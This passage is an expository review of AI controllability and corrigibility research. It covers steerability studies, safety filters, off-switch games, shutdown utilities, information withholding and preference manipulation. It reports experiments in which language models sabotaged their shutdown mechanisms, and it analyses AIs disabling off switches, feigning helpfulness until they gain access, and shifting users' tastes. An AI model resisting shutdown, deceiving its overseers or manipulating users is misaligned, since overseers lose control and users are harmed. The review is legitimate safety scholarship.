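A bin that never appears in the sample is unreachable only in the sense that the chosen inputs produce it less than 5% of the time. A better prompt might still produce it. In the experiment where several models turned out not to be fully controllable, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input produces the requested levels of formality, including 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.1% would raise the number of dialogues needed per starting prompt from 182 to about 9,300.

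Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new choice of inputs, starting prompts or readout. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) therefore go too far in *Controllable AI* when they say that no permitted sequence of prompts can reach the unvisited region and that the guarantee doesn't depend on any particular distribution of prompts.

The last step of the algorithm can also discard too much. It is certain to keep an output only if that output is reachable from every starting prompt, although Cheng and colleagues say that it keeps everything in the α-controllable set. An output reachable from 95% of starting prompts belongs in the 0.1-controllable set, but it is kept after 57 comparisons only about 5% of the time. A positive result from the algorithm is therefore more informative than a negative one. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a less strict version that keeps any output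 reachable from at least 90% of the sampled prompts, although the formula for k was derived for the strict version.

### What small models could reach

Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories of a given formality. After each miss, the model received an automatic reply with the story's formality score, the score the user wanted, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With no examples in the first request, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

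Feedback didn't reliably bring the models closer to the target, and they often overshot it. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was supposed to write something 96.31% formal, and its first attempt scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, it asked the reader to proceed to a location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and then "at once" again, and never scored below 99.6%. This dialogue still counts as reaching its target, because an error of 3 points is within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 points). In another dialogue, the model was asked for 25.65% and scored 12.27%, then 25.24%.

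Results on other tasks were hard to predict from these:

- **Word length.** Asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B could be steered to 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B to 18% and Qwen3-4B to 7%. Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox.
- **Odd and even numbers.** Only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed, because a high average can hide starting prompts from which one kind is out of reach.
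- **Colour saturation.** Two image models could produce the whole range, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. A user could get any level by trying often enough, but not by asking for it.
- **Object counts.** Cheng and colleagues asked image models for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.5 objects, although it did tend to draw more when asked for more.

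The image tests used only an empty starting state, so they show which outputs are reachable from that state but not whether those outputs are reachable from others.

Among versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range kept rising with size. Faithfulness levelled off between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and without examples even the largest version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. All of these models are small by current standards, and few people ask for a story that is 25.65% formal. The results show that control can fail on simple tasks, but not how often it fails with the strongest models.

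### What people manage to reach

An automatic script supplied the prompts in those experiments. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how well real people do. Let r be the value of an output to a user. The shortfall between the best output imaginable and the one she ends up with has two parts:

shortfall = (best r imaginable − best r the model can produce) + (best r the model can produce − r she gets)

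The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal image is worth 10 to her, the best one the model can make is worth 9, and she ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4. Because the steerability gap is larger, a better way of directing this model would help her more than a better image generator.

Measuring the second gap normally requires knowing what the user wants and what the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues worked around both requirements by generating an image with a model, showing it to a participant and asking her to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. The model has already produced the target, so the first gap is zero.

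They tested ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, with 277 participants and 554 target images. Other people rated the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that raters found unsatisfactory | 60% |
| Attempts that raters found very satisfactory | 10% |
| Fifth attempt closer to the target than the first | 62% (chance: 50%) |
| First prompt described the target better than the image it produced | 54% |

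The last row suggests that poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In more than half of cases, the prompt fitted the target better than it fitted the model's output.

Even much of the improvement people did achieve may come from luck, since one of several attempts is likely to turn out better than the first. To estimate this effect, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. They then compared the best attempt with the first, using an automatic measure of similarity. Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts. People did learn something from the images they saw, but much of their apparent ability to steer the model came from sampling repeatedly.

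In a smaller test with five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people repeatedly prompted a model to rewrite a headline to match a target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time. Participants couldn't use words that appeared only in the target headline, which made the task harder than most real requests.

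#### Choosing instead of describing

Making a model less capable is an easy way to close the steerability gap. Image models start from random noise. When Vafa and colleagues restricted one model to a single noise pattern, people steered it better, but it could produce fewer of the images they might want.

Changing how people give directions worked without that drawback. In a study with 500 participants, one group rewrote their prompts as usual. Another group wrote one prompt and then, in each round, kept the current image or picked one of two suggested variations. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning with simulated users to decide how different the suggestions should be. For ordinary pictures, the final image was closer to the target than the first image 74% of the time for people who picked variations and 55% of the time for people who rewrote prompts. The average improvement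 was also about twice as large with variations, and about 2.5 times as large for abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words.

That study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already old, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to newer models. The explanation that recognising a better image takes less skill than describing one probably still applies.

#### Stronger models

Newer evidence is mostly indirect. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for designing textures, people who used Google's image model Nano Banana praised it for following detailed requests faithfully but struggled when they couldn't describe the texture they wanted. Some felt that prompting could only express what was already in their heads. This suggests that better models shrink the part of the gap caused by ignored instructions, but not the part caused by the difficulty of describing what one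 wants.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested methods for steering language models towards particular traits and styles of language, and found that the methods worked less well as the goal became more specific. It used only single prompts, so it doesn't show whether further turns would help. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models often keep to the helpful character they were trained to adopt, even when a user wants something at odds with it.

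### Acting on outputs alone

Amo Alonso and Pavone explain why steering by prompts is harder than other ways of controlling a model. They divide a generative model into four nested processes. The fastest mixes information between tokens, the next passes it through the network's layers, the third builds up an output step by step, and the slowest is the exchange with the outside world. Each step of a slower process requires a complete run of the faster ones inside it.

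An engineer with access to the layers can use state feedback, which means reading the system's internal state and correcting it directly. Suppose a formula reads a feature such as negativity from a layer's activations h as W · h, and the reading should stay at or below 7. If W = (3, 4) and the reading is 12, the smallest sufficient correction is

(7 − 12) × W / (3² + 4²) = (−0.6, −0.8)

Adding this to the activations brings the reading to exactly 7. If the reading is already low enough, the engineer changes nothing. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that this method made Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping it as natural as before.

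A user has only output feedback. In round n, the model produces an action aₙ from its context cₙ, the user measures some feature ζₙ of that action, and she responds with an intervention ιₙ:

aₙ = Φ(cₙ), ζₙ = Γ(aₙ), cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ)

Here Φ is the whole generation process, Γ is her measurement, and ψ is the rule by which the world and her message change the context. She can choose ιₙ but doesn't know ψ, and she can neither read nor set the internal state. In the formality dialogues, for example, the feedback included exactly how far off the text was, but not which change inside the model would lower the score by three points.

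How much is hidden from the user depends on the system. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's chat example, the context is the text of the conversation, which the user can read and add to, so only the model's computations are hidden. If the system is an agent that browses websites and calls other software, its context also contains a lot of material the user never sees. The user then has to act on a belief about the state, like the decision maker in a POMDP.

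She also responds only after the inner processes have finished and the system has acted. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore regard control at this level as a last line of defence and recommend controlling the inner levels as well, although nobody has yet combined controllers for all four levels. Whether she can still stop the system at that point is a separate problem.

### States from which failure can still be avoided

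Safe-set models reverse the roles. The AI does the steering, and the person is the part of the system that it can't fully predict. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values, which belong in the reward, from her needs, which are constraints that must hold at all times. States that violate a need, for instance because she is injured or financially ruined, make up the failure set F. The safe set contains the states from which the AI can avoid F for good:

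Ω = { z₀ : some AI policy keeps zₜ outside F at every t, whatever the person does within allowed limits }

The state z is the AI's internal state, because the AI can base its decisions only on that. An output is reachable if at least one sequence of inputs leads to it, but a state is safe only if the AI has a policy that works against every allowed response.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to a shopping agent that must get a cart under $50 and can remove only a few items before checkout. Suppose that the cart totals $90, its two dearest items cost $25 and $20, and the agent can remove two items. The margin is the amount left under the budget at checkout if the agent does its best and the person does her worst:

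| Situation | Total at checkout | Margin | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two removals left | $45 | $5 | Yes |
| One removal left, after removing a $5 item | $60 | −$10 | No |
| Two removals left, and she may then add an item for up to $4 | $49 | $1 | Yes |
| Two removals left, and she may then add an item for up to $10 | $55 | −$5 | No |

In the second row, nothing has gone wrong yet, but failure has become unavoidable. A check that looked only for carts being bought over budget would notice too late. The general form of the margin is the safety value function,

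V(z₀) = max over AI policies of min over allowed human policies of min over t of ℓ(zₜ)

where ℓ measures the distance from failure and is negative inside F. The safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0.

The last two rows differ only in which actions the analysis allows the person to take. If it allows too many, hardly any state is safe and the AI becomes too cautious to be useful, but if it allows too few, she may do something the guarantee doesn't cover. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest, for example, excluding harmful actions that she takes knowing their consequences.

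#### Safety filters

An AI that only stayed in the safe set would be of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac let it pursue its task and add a safety filter. A monitor checks whether a fallback policy could still prevent failure after the AI's proposed action, and the filter replaces the action only if it couldn't. In their example of the child and the microwave, the filter would replace "take a bowl" with an instruction to take a microwave-safe one.

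They prove that the system never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's task policy, if the starting state passes the check, the monitor's predictions are accurate, and the person stays within the allowed limits. A poor fallback policy doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the filter intervene more often. The guarantee covers only failures that the AI can recognise, such as a collision detected by a driver-assistance system, and a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone.

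Pandya and colleagues trained such a filter, ReGuard, from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Most existing guardrails refuse or block an unsafe action, but a system that refuses to steer a car towards safety can cause an accident. In simulated driving from text descriptions, the results with each model in full control were as follows:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% |
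| Model trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% |
| ReGuard, trained on the eventual consequences | 77.3% |
| Filter with direct access to the car's true position | 85.2% |

ReGuard was overconfident, flagging only 56% of the actions that its own fallback policy would fail to recover from. On the shopping task, it succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o and two more than the model it was trained from.

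In the experiment closest to human-AI interaction, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26% to 42%. ReGuard adapted to this driver by stressing the danger and writing its instructions in capitals. ReGuard received the correct steering action each time and only had to persuade the driver to take it, so the remaining failures show how little control advice can provide.

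These results are also far from the guarantee in the theorem, partly because the training was imperfect and partly because the equation that Pandya and colleagues use to compute V averages over what might happen next. If half of the possible outcomes have a value of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, and the state counts as safe although it leads to failure half the time. A guarantee would require using the worst outcome instead of the average, which would make the filter more cautious. Training also requires a simulator that reproduces the real consequences of each action, and many tasks people give to AI agents don't have one.

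## Stopping the AI, correcting it and withholding information

A person who can't steer an AI to what she wants may still be able to stop it, if it lets her. An AI with almost any goal has a reason not to let her, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it allows people to switch it off or change its objective.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an AI would leave its off switch alone if it shared the person's reward, as in an assistance game, but was unsure what she wanted. The AI is considering an action whose utility to her is U. She knows U, but the AI has only a belief about it. The AI can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch it off.

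Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Her decision works like information about U that the AI receives before choosing, which can't lower its expected payoff. This benefit depends on the AI treating her decision as evidence about U. If it expected her to press the switch at random, deferring would be worth something between −2 and 0, and the AI would do at least as well by switching itself off.

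#### When she makes mistakes

If she decides wrongly with probability q in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 20 × q = 6 − 14q

Once q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, this is negative and the AI does better to switch itself off. The more confident the AI is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

| AI's belief that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | The AI defers if her error rate is below |
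|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so it bypasses her if it thinks she could ever be wrong. Sometimes we want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) covers AIs that learn a person's utilities from preferences she reports. It similarly concludes that if she is imperfectly rational, an AI that makes predictions without representing its own uncertainty may disable its off switch.

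A Boltzmann-rational person makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, which makes her more useful as a judge. With β = 0.1, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, so deferring is worth 3.4. If the AI's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the best alternative by

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the AI's best guess)

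The slope is how fast her probability of allowing the action rises with U, so the first term is large when the AI is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on what is at stake. The second term is what the AI would lose if her interventions were random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the AI more uncertain about the human's preferences strengthened its incentive to defer, but the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because an AI that knows little about the human's preferences can't tell which action to propose.

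The model also assumes that her decision is the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI had another way to learn U, it might disable the switch, learn U that way, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists having another source of information and being poorly calibrated among the conditions under which deference fails. It also describes a result by Milli and colleagues that an AI with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her preferences than by obeying every order.

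#### More rounds and costly answers

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how small changes to the game remove the AI's incentive to defer. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the AI proposes one of two possible actions in the first. The human tells it to switch off. The AI correctly concludes that the action is bad, but the other action might be good and there are 99 rounds left, so it stays on and proposes that one next. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this problem. If she tells the AI to switch off when she could have said "wait", the AI can infer that the other action isn't worth trying either.

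In longer games she also has to judge longer plans, so she makes more mistakes. She could approve one small step at a time, but then she has to answer constantly. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. In the table's third row, deferring gains only 0.2 over acting, so the AI should stop asking if answering lowers her payoff by more than that. Freedman and Gleave point out that such an AI might still obey an order to switch off, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

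### Carey's objection

These results assume that the AI has the right kind of uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a programming error can remove the AI's incentive to obey exactly when a person most needs the off switch.

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So the risky path is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. An AI with this error calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the human says about θ. There is a 5% chance that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, in which case she gets −50. She gets at most 2 in the other cases, so the game is worth at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6 to her.

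A shutdown command doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. The faulty AI is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula that contains it, so it expects no benefit from stopping. A wrong prior has the same effect. In the off-switch example, an AI that was mistakenly certain of +10 and thought the human might err would act, with an average result of −2 instead of 6.

If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe path and shut the AI down if it goes the other way. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty AI may find a route that avoids the place where the command works. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what the AI would have expected from carrying on, trivial differences decide what it does. It accepts shutdown if avoiding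 the button would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids the button if it can gain a little by reusing the button's parts.

#### Replies

In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, the project's adviser accepted that this is a real problem but replied that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. As far as the adviser knew, the inventors of assistance games had never believed that the off-switch result covered such errors. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't answer Carey's practical point, because people want an off switch for situations in which something else has already gone wrong.

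Another reply is to make the AI uncertain about more things. A reader commenting on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* blames the problem on a wrong model of how people's values lead to their actions, and says that human irrationality does little harm if the AI models it correctly. Freedman agrees that this is a severe problem and favours using several models of the person, since nobody can make one model perfect. This helps with errors that the designers can anticipate. Carey responds that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the necessary calculations are intractable.

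Milli and colleagues proposed a check for wrong models. The AI obeys for a trial period, tests whether its model predicts the person's orders, and defers permanently if the model fails. Carey describes an AI that this check would miss. The AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its predictions therefore look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it always performs the bad action. Carey would prefer an AI with a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove. Much less of the system would then have to be correct, but Carey leaves open how to build such an AI.

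### When each party knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the person and the AI separate observations. They find that an AI that shares her goals may then act without giving her the chance to switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational and neither party's model is wrong.

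In their file-deletion game, a person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for deleting her files, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

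If the AI always asks first, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which the human allows when she is on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code is safe enough to run without asking, and if the AI did ask, she would refuse it when it is worth +3 and allow it when it is worth −1. Requiring the AI always to ask would lower the average payoff by 0.75.

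A person who never considers why the AI is asking would still refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, and the AI's best response to her is the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on an elaborate code between them.

#### More information and more messages

If the AI knows nothing relevant that she doesn't know, it can always defer without loss. If she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't know, it never needs to. It would be natural to expect that informing her better always leads the AI to defer more, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three versions and two types of code:

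| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the AI does best by always asking. She then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 6/6 = 1. If she sees the full version number, the AI does best by running code A without asking and asking about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. The full version number helps her judge code B, but she can use it properly only if the AI asks about code B alone.

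Communication has similarly mixed effects. In the first game, an AI that could send one word, "legacy" or "modern", could always defer, and she would run the code only when it worked, for an average payoff of 2. In general, an AI that can tell her everything it has observed can always defer. When the set of messages is limited, however, Garber and colleagues prove that adding one more message can take an AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. In optimal play, extra information or messages never lower the average payoff, so the payoff can rise while deference falls.

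Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice. Their model has one round and assumes feedback is free. Its payoffs may also leave out things the human cares about, in which case an AI that bypasses her to raise the payoff may be doing something she wouldn't want.

### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that ordinary utility functions are unsuitable for both deferral and shutdown. They also object to how earlier work represents human error. They say *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, which real people don't do.

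Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are incomplete if she finds some options incomparable. For example, she might be unable to rank a tactful answer against a blunter but more thorough one, yet not consider them equally good. Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually make evaluators pick one answer anyway. An evaluator who can't rank two answers may then pick one today and the other tomorrow.

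An AI that assumes complete preferences will interpret this reversal as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who is forced to choose between incomparable options looks irrational to such an AI, which weakens its reason to defer to her. If the AI concluded from such reversals that q was above 3/7 in the off-switch example, it would switch itself off instead of asking. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want AIs that can represent that a person can't compare some options.

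#### Why a large penalty isn't enough

Thornley shows that an AI that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. If it prefers the button unpressed, it will try to prevent people from pressing it, and if it prefers the button pressed, it will try to get them to press it.

Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned that they would be shut down before finishing a series of tasks. Some of the models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could continue. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over users' messages.

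An AI that added 1,000 points for following shutdown instructions to its points for the task would disobey whenever disobeying gained it more than 1,000 task points. Raising the bonus to a million would only raise the threshold to a million. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning enough of a smaller value always exceeds a larger one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to be infinitely more important than another.

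Benavoli and colleagues use lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. The AI compares options first by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties:

| She says | Option | Follows the instruction | Task points | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut down" | Shut down | 1 | 0 | Chosen |
| "Shut down" | Carry on | 0 | 1,000,000 | Rejected |
| "Stay on" | Shut down | 0 | 0 | Rejected |
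| "Stay on" | Carry on | 1 | 10 | Chosen |

The first score depends on what she says, so the AI gets no bonus for shutting down when she wants it to stay on.

An absolute priority causes problems when the AI is uncertain. If the AI ranks options by the probability of following her instruction, a one-in-a-billion improvement in that probability outweighs any amount of useful work, so the AI might spend all its time guarding the button. The proposal also describes the preferences an AI should have without giving a way to produce them, and Benavoli and colleagues say that such preferences are hard to learn from data. Carey's objection also applies, because a bug could affect how the AI recognises an instruction.

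### Revising an incomplete objective

Stopping an AI is the most drastic way to correct it. A person can also change its objective while it keeps working. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the AI's objective.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each, and the other two at 7:

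| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designers gain at first, because the system improves attributes that were in short supply. But it keeps taking resources from the attributes they left out, until the designers end up worse off than when they started.

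Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete objective can reduce true utility below any level. This requires that an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough, and that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, typically because each attribute has diminishing returns. The result holds even if the AI is neither hostile nor badly designed, as long as it keeps optimising.

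#### What regular revision can achieve

Suppose the designers can check the state at regular intervals and then keep the objective, change it or switch the system off. They should include in the objective the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources used. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two attributes with about 0.07, so the original objective is right at first. When all four attributes reach level 5, their sensitivities are equal. The designers should then switch the system off, which preserves the rise in utility from 16 to 20.

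The guarantee of improvement depends on several assumptions:

- The designers can see all the attributes and know how much each one matters to them at the moment.
- The system doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy well-being for no gain in revenue, the best worst-case policy would be to switch it off immediately.
- The system changes little between checks. If the designers in the example looked again only when revenue and engagement had reached 7, the whole gain would be gone.
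- The system doesn't obstruct the revisions.

The last assumption raises the off-switch problem again, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The first is demanding too, since a person who judges by appearances may revise the objective in the wrong direction. In general, revision guarantees the best possible outcome only if the system also leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, which is difficult to ensure when nobody has listed those attributes.

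### Deciding what the AI may see

A person can also limit an AI by withholding information from it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or do harm and must decide which facts about patients to reveal to it.

Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. With no further information, the designer treats nobody. The designer could instead give the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI's answer must fit the known 40% overall rate of need.

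In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and a helpful AI says so. The designer then earns 0.4. A harmful AI could claim instead that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim passes the check. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

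Revealing a rarer attribute limits the damage. If just under 20% of patients have the attribute, the AI can't persuade the designer to treat the rest, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and half of them is more than 40% of all patients.

| What the designer reveals | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the probability of a harmful AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that 40% of patients have | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
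| An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the middle option is never uniquely best, and the designer switches from full trust to none at 1/2. A designer who tolerates only limited harm can still choose something in between. If 30% need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients, the attribute should single out no more than 10%.

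These thresholds are based on the most useful possible attribute for a helpful AI and the most exploitable one for a harmful AI. If the designer expects the attribute to be a weak predictor of who needs treatment, a helpful AI can help less and the thresholds change. The protection also depends on reliable data about the overall rate, because the designer needs that data to reject the AI's more extreme claims.

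#### Access that the user controls

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, consider a personal assistant whose user decides from day to day what it can see. She might connect her calendar, add data from her watch, or disconnect both. Let S be her current situation, H everything the assistant has observed along with her access settings, and A its action. Then

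I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I is mutual information. The assistant's actions can't reflect her situation more closely than its observations do. Suppose she is equally likely to be rested or tired and, independently, to have a deadline or not, which makes two bits of information. If the assistant sees only her calendar, its plans can depend on the deadline but not on her tiredness, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. Data from her watch could. The inequality is only an upper limit, and an assistant could use what it knows about her badly or against her.

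After each action, the user can widen, narrow or withdraw the assistant's access. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish her immediate rating of an action from her later judgement of whether it was good for her. They call a change in access cooperative if she controls it and it improves the later judgement. They call wider access extractive if it doesn't improve that judgement, even if she uses the assistant more. A new assistant needs information to be useful, but users want evidence that it is useful before they share information. In a field study that Talebirad and colleagues cite, people who told a chatbot more about their circumstances got more relevant suggestions, but inaccurate suggestions and privacy concerns discouraged some from sharing.

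The framework has no rule for how users change access. Its own evidence is a preliminary account of one person using a prototype for six months. The framework also relies on usefulness as a sign that wider access is safe. A misaligned assistant could give good advice until it had the access it wanted, and Fudenberg and Liang's calculation shows how much more harm it could then do.

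## When the interaction changes the person

In the models so far, θ is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. But months of using an assistant may change what a person wants. If θ is part of the state, the AI's actions can change it. An AI that maximises a user's satisfaction can then do so by satisfying the preferences she already has or by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

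### A decision process whose reward can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has states S, AI actions A, a set Θ of possible values of θ, a reward function R_θ for each of them, and a transition function that covers both the state and θ:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows θ and how it changes, so it doesn't have to infer her preferences. But two reward functions can assign different values to the same event, and nothing in the model determines which should count.

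Suppose a music app serves a listener for ten rounds. By her current taste, a round of folk is worth 1 and a round of techno is worth 0. Left alone, she would keep playing folk. The app can use one round to introduce her to techno. After that, a round of techno is worth 2 to her and a round of folk is worth 0. The introductory round is worth 0 by either taste.

| Plan | Total by her old taste | Total by her new taste |
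|---|---|---|
| Folk for ten rounds | 10 | 0 |
| The introduction, then techno for nine rounds | 0 | 18 |

The app should play folk if we judge it by her old taste, and change her taste if we judge it by her new one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best according to every taste she could end up with.

Making θ part of the state doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An ordinary decision process needs a single reward for each round, and the obvious choice is to score each round by the listener's taste at the time. Converting her then earns 0 + 9 × 2 = 18, compared with 10 for folk, so this scoring rule already favours conversion.

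### Eight answers to whose taste counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to the listener, they give these results:

| Objective | Taste that judges each round | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste in that round | Convert her |
| Final reward | Her taste after the last round | Convert her |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Folk |
| Natural-shifts reward | The taste she would have had in that round without the app | Folk |
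| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste in that round, but the app may not alter how her taste develops | Folk |
| Myopic reward | Her taste in that round, ignoring all later rounds | Folk |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer chooses | Folk for ten rounds, or techno for ten rounds |
| ParetoUD | Every possible taste, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as leaving her alone | Folk |

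Under real-time reward, the incentive to influence her depends on the number of rounds. Over H rounds, conversion earns 2(H − 1) and folk earns H, so conversion is better when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two tastes, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours the change whenever the exchange is long enough.

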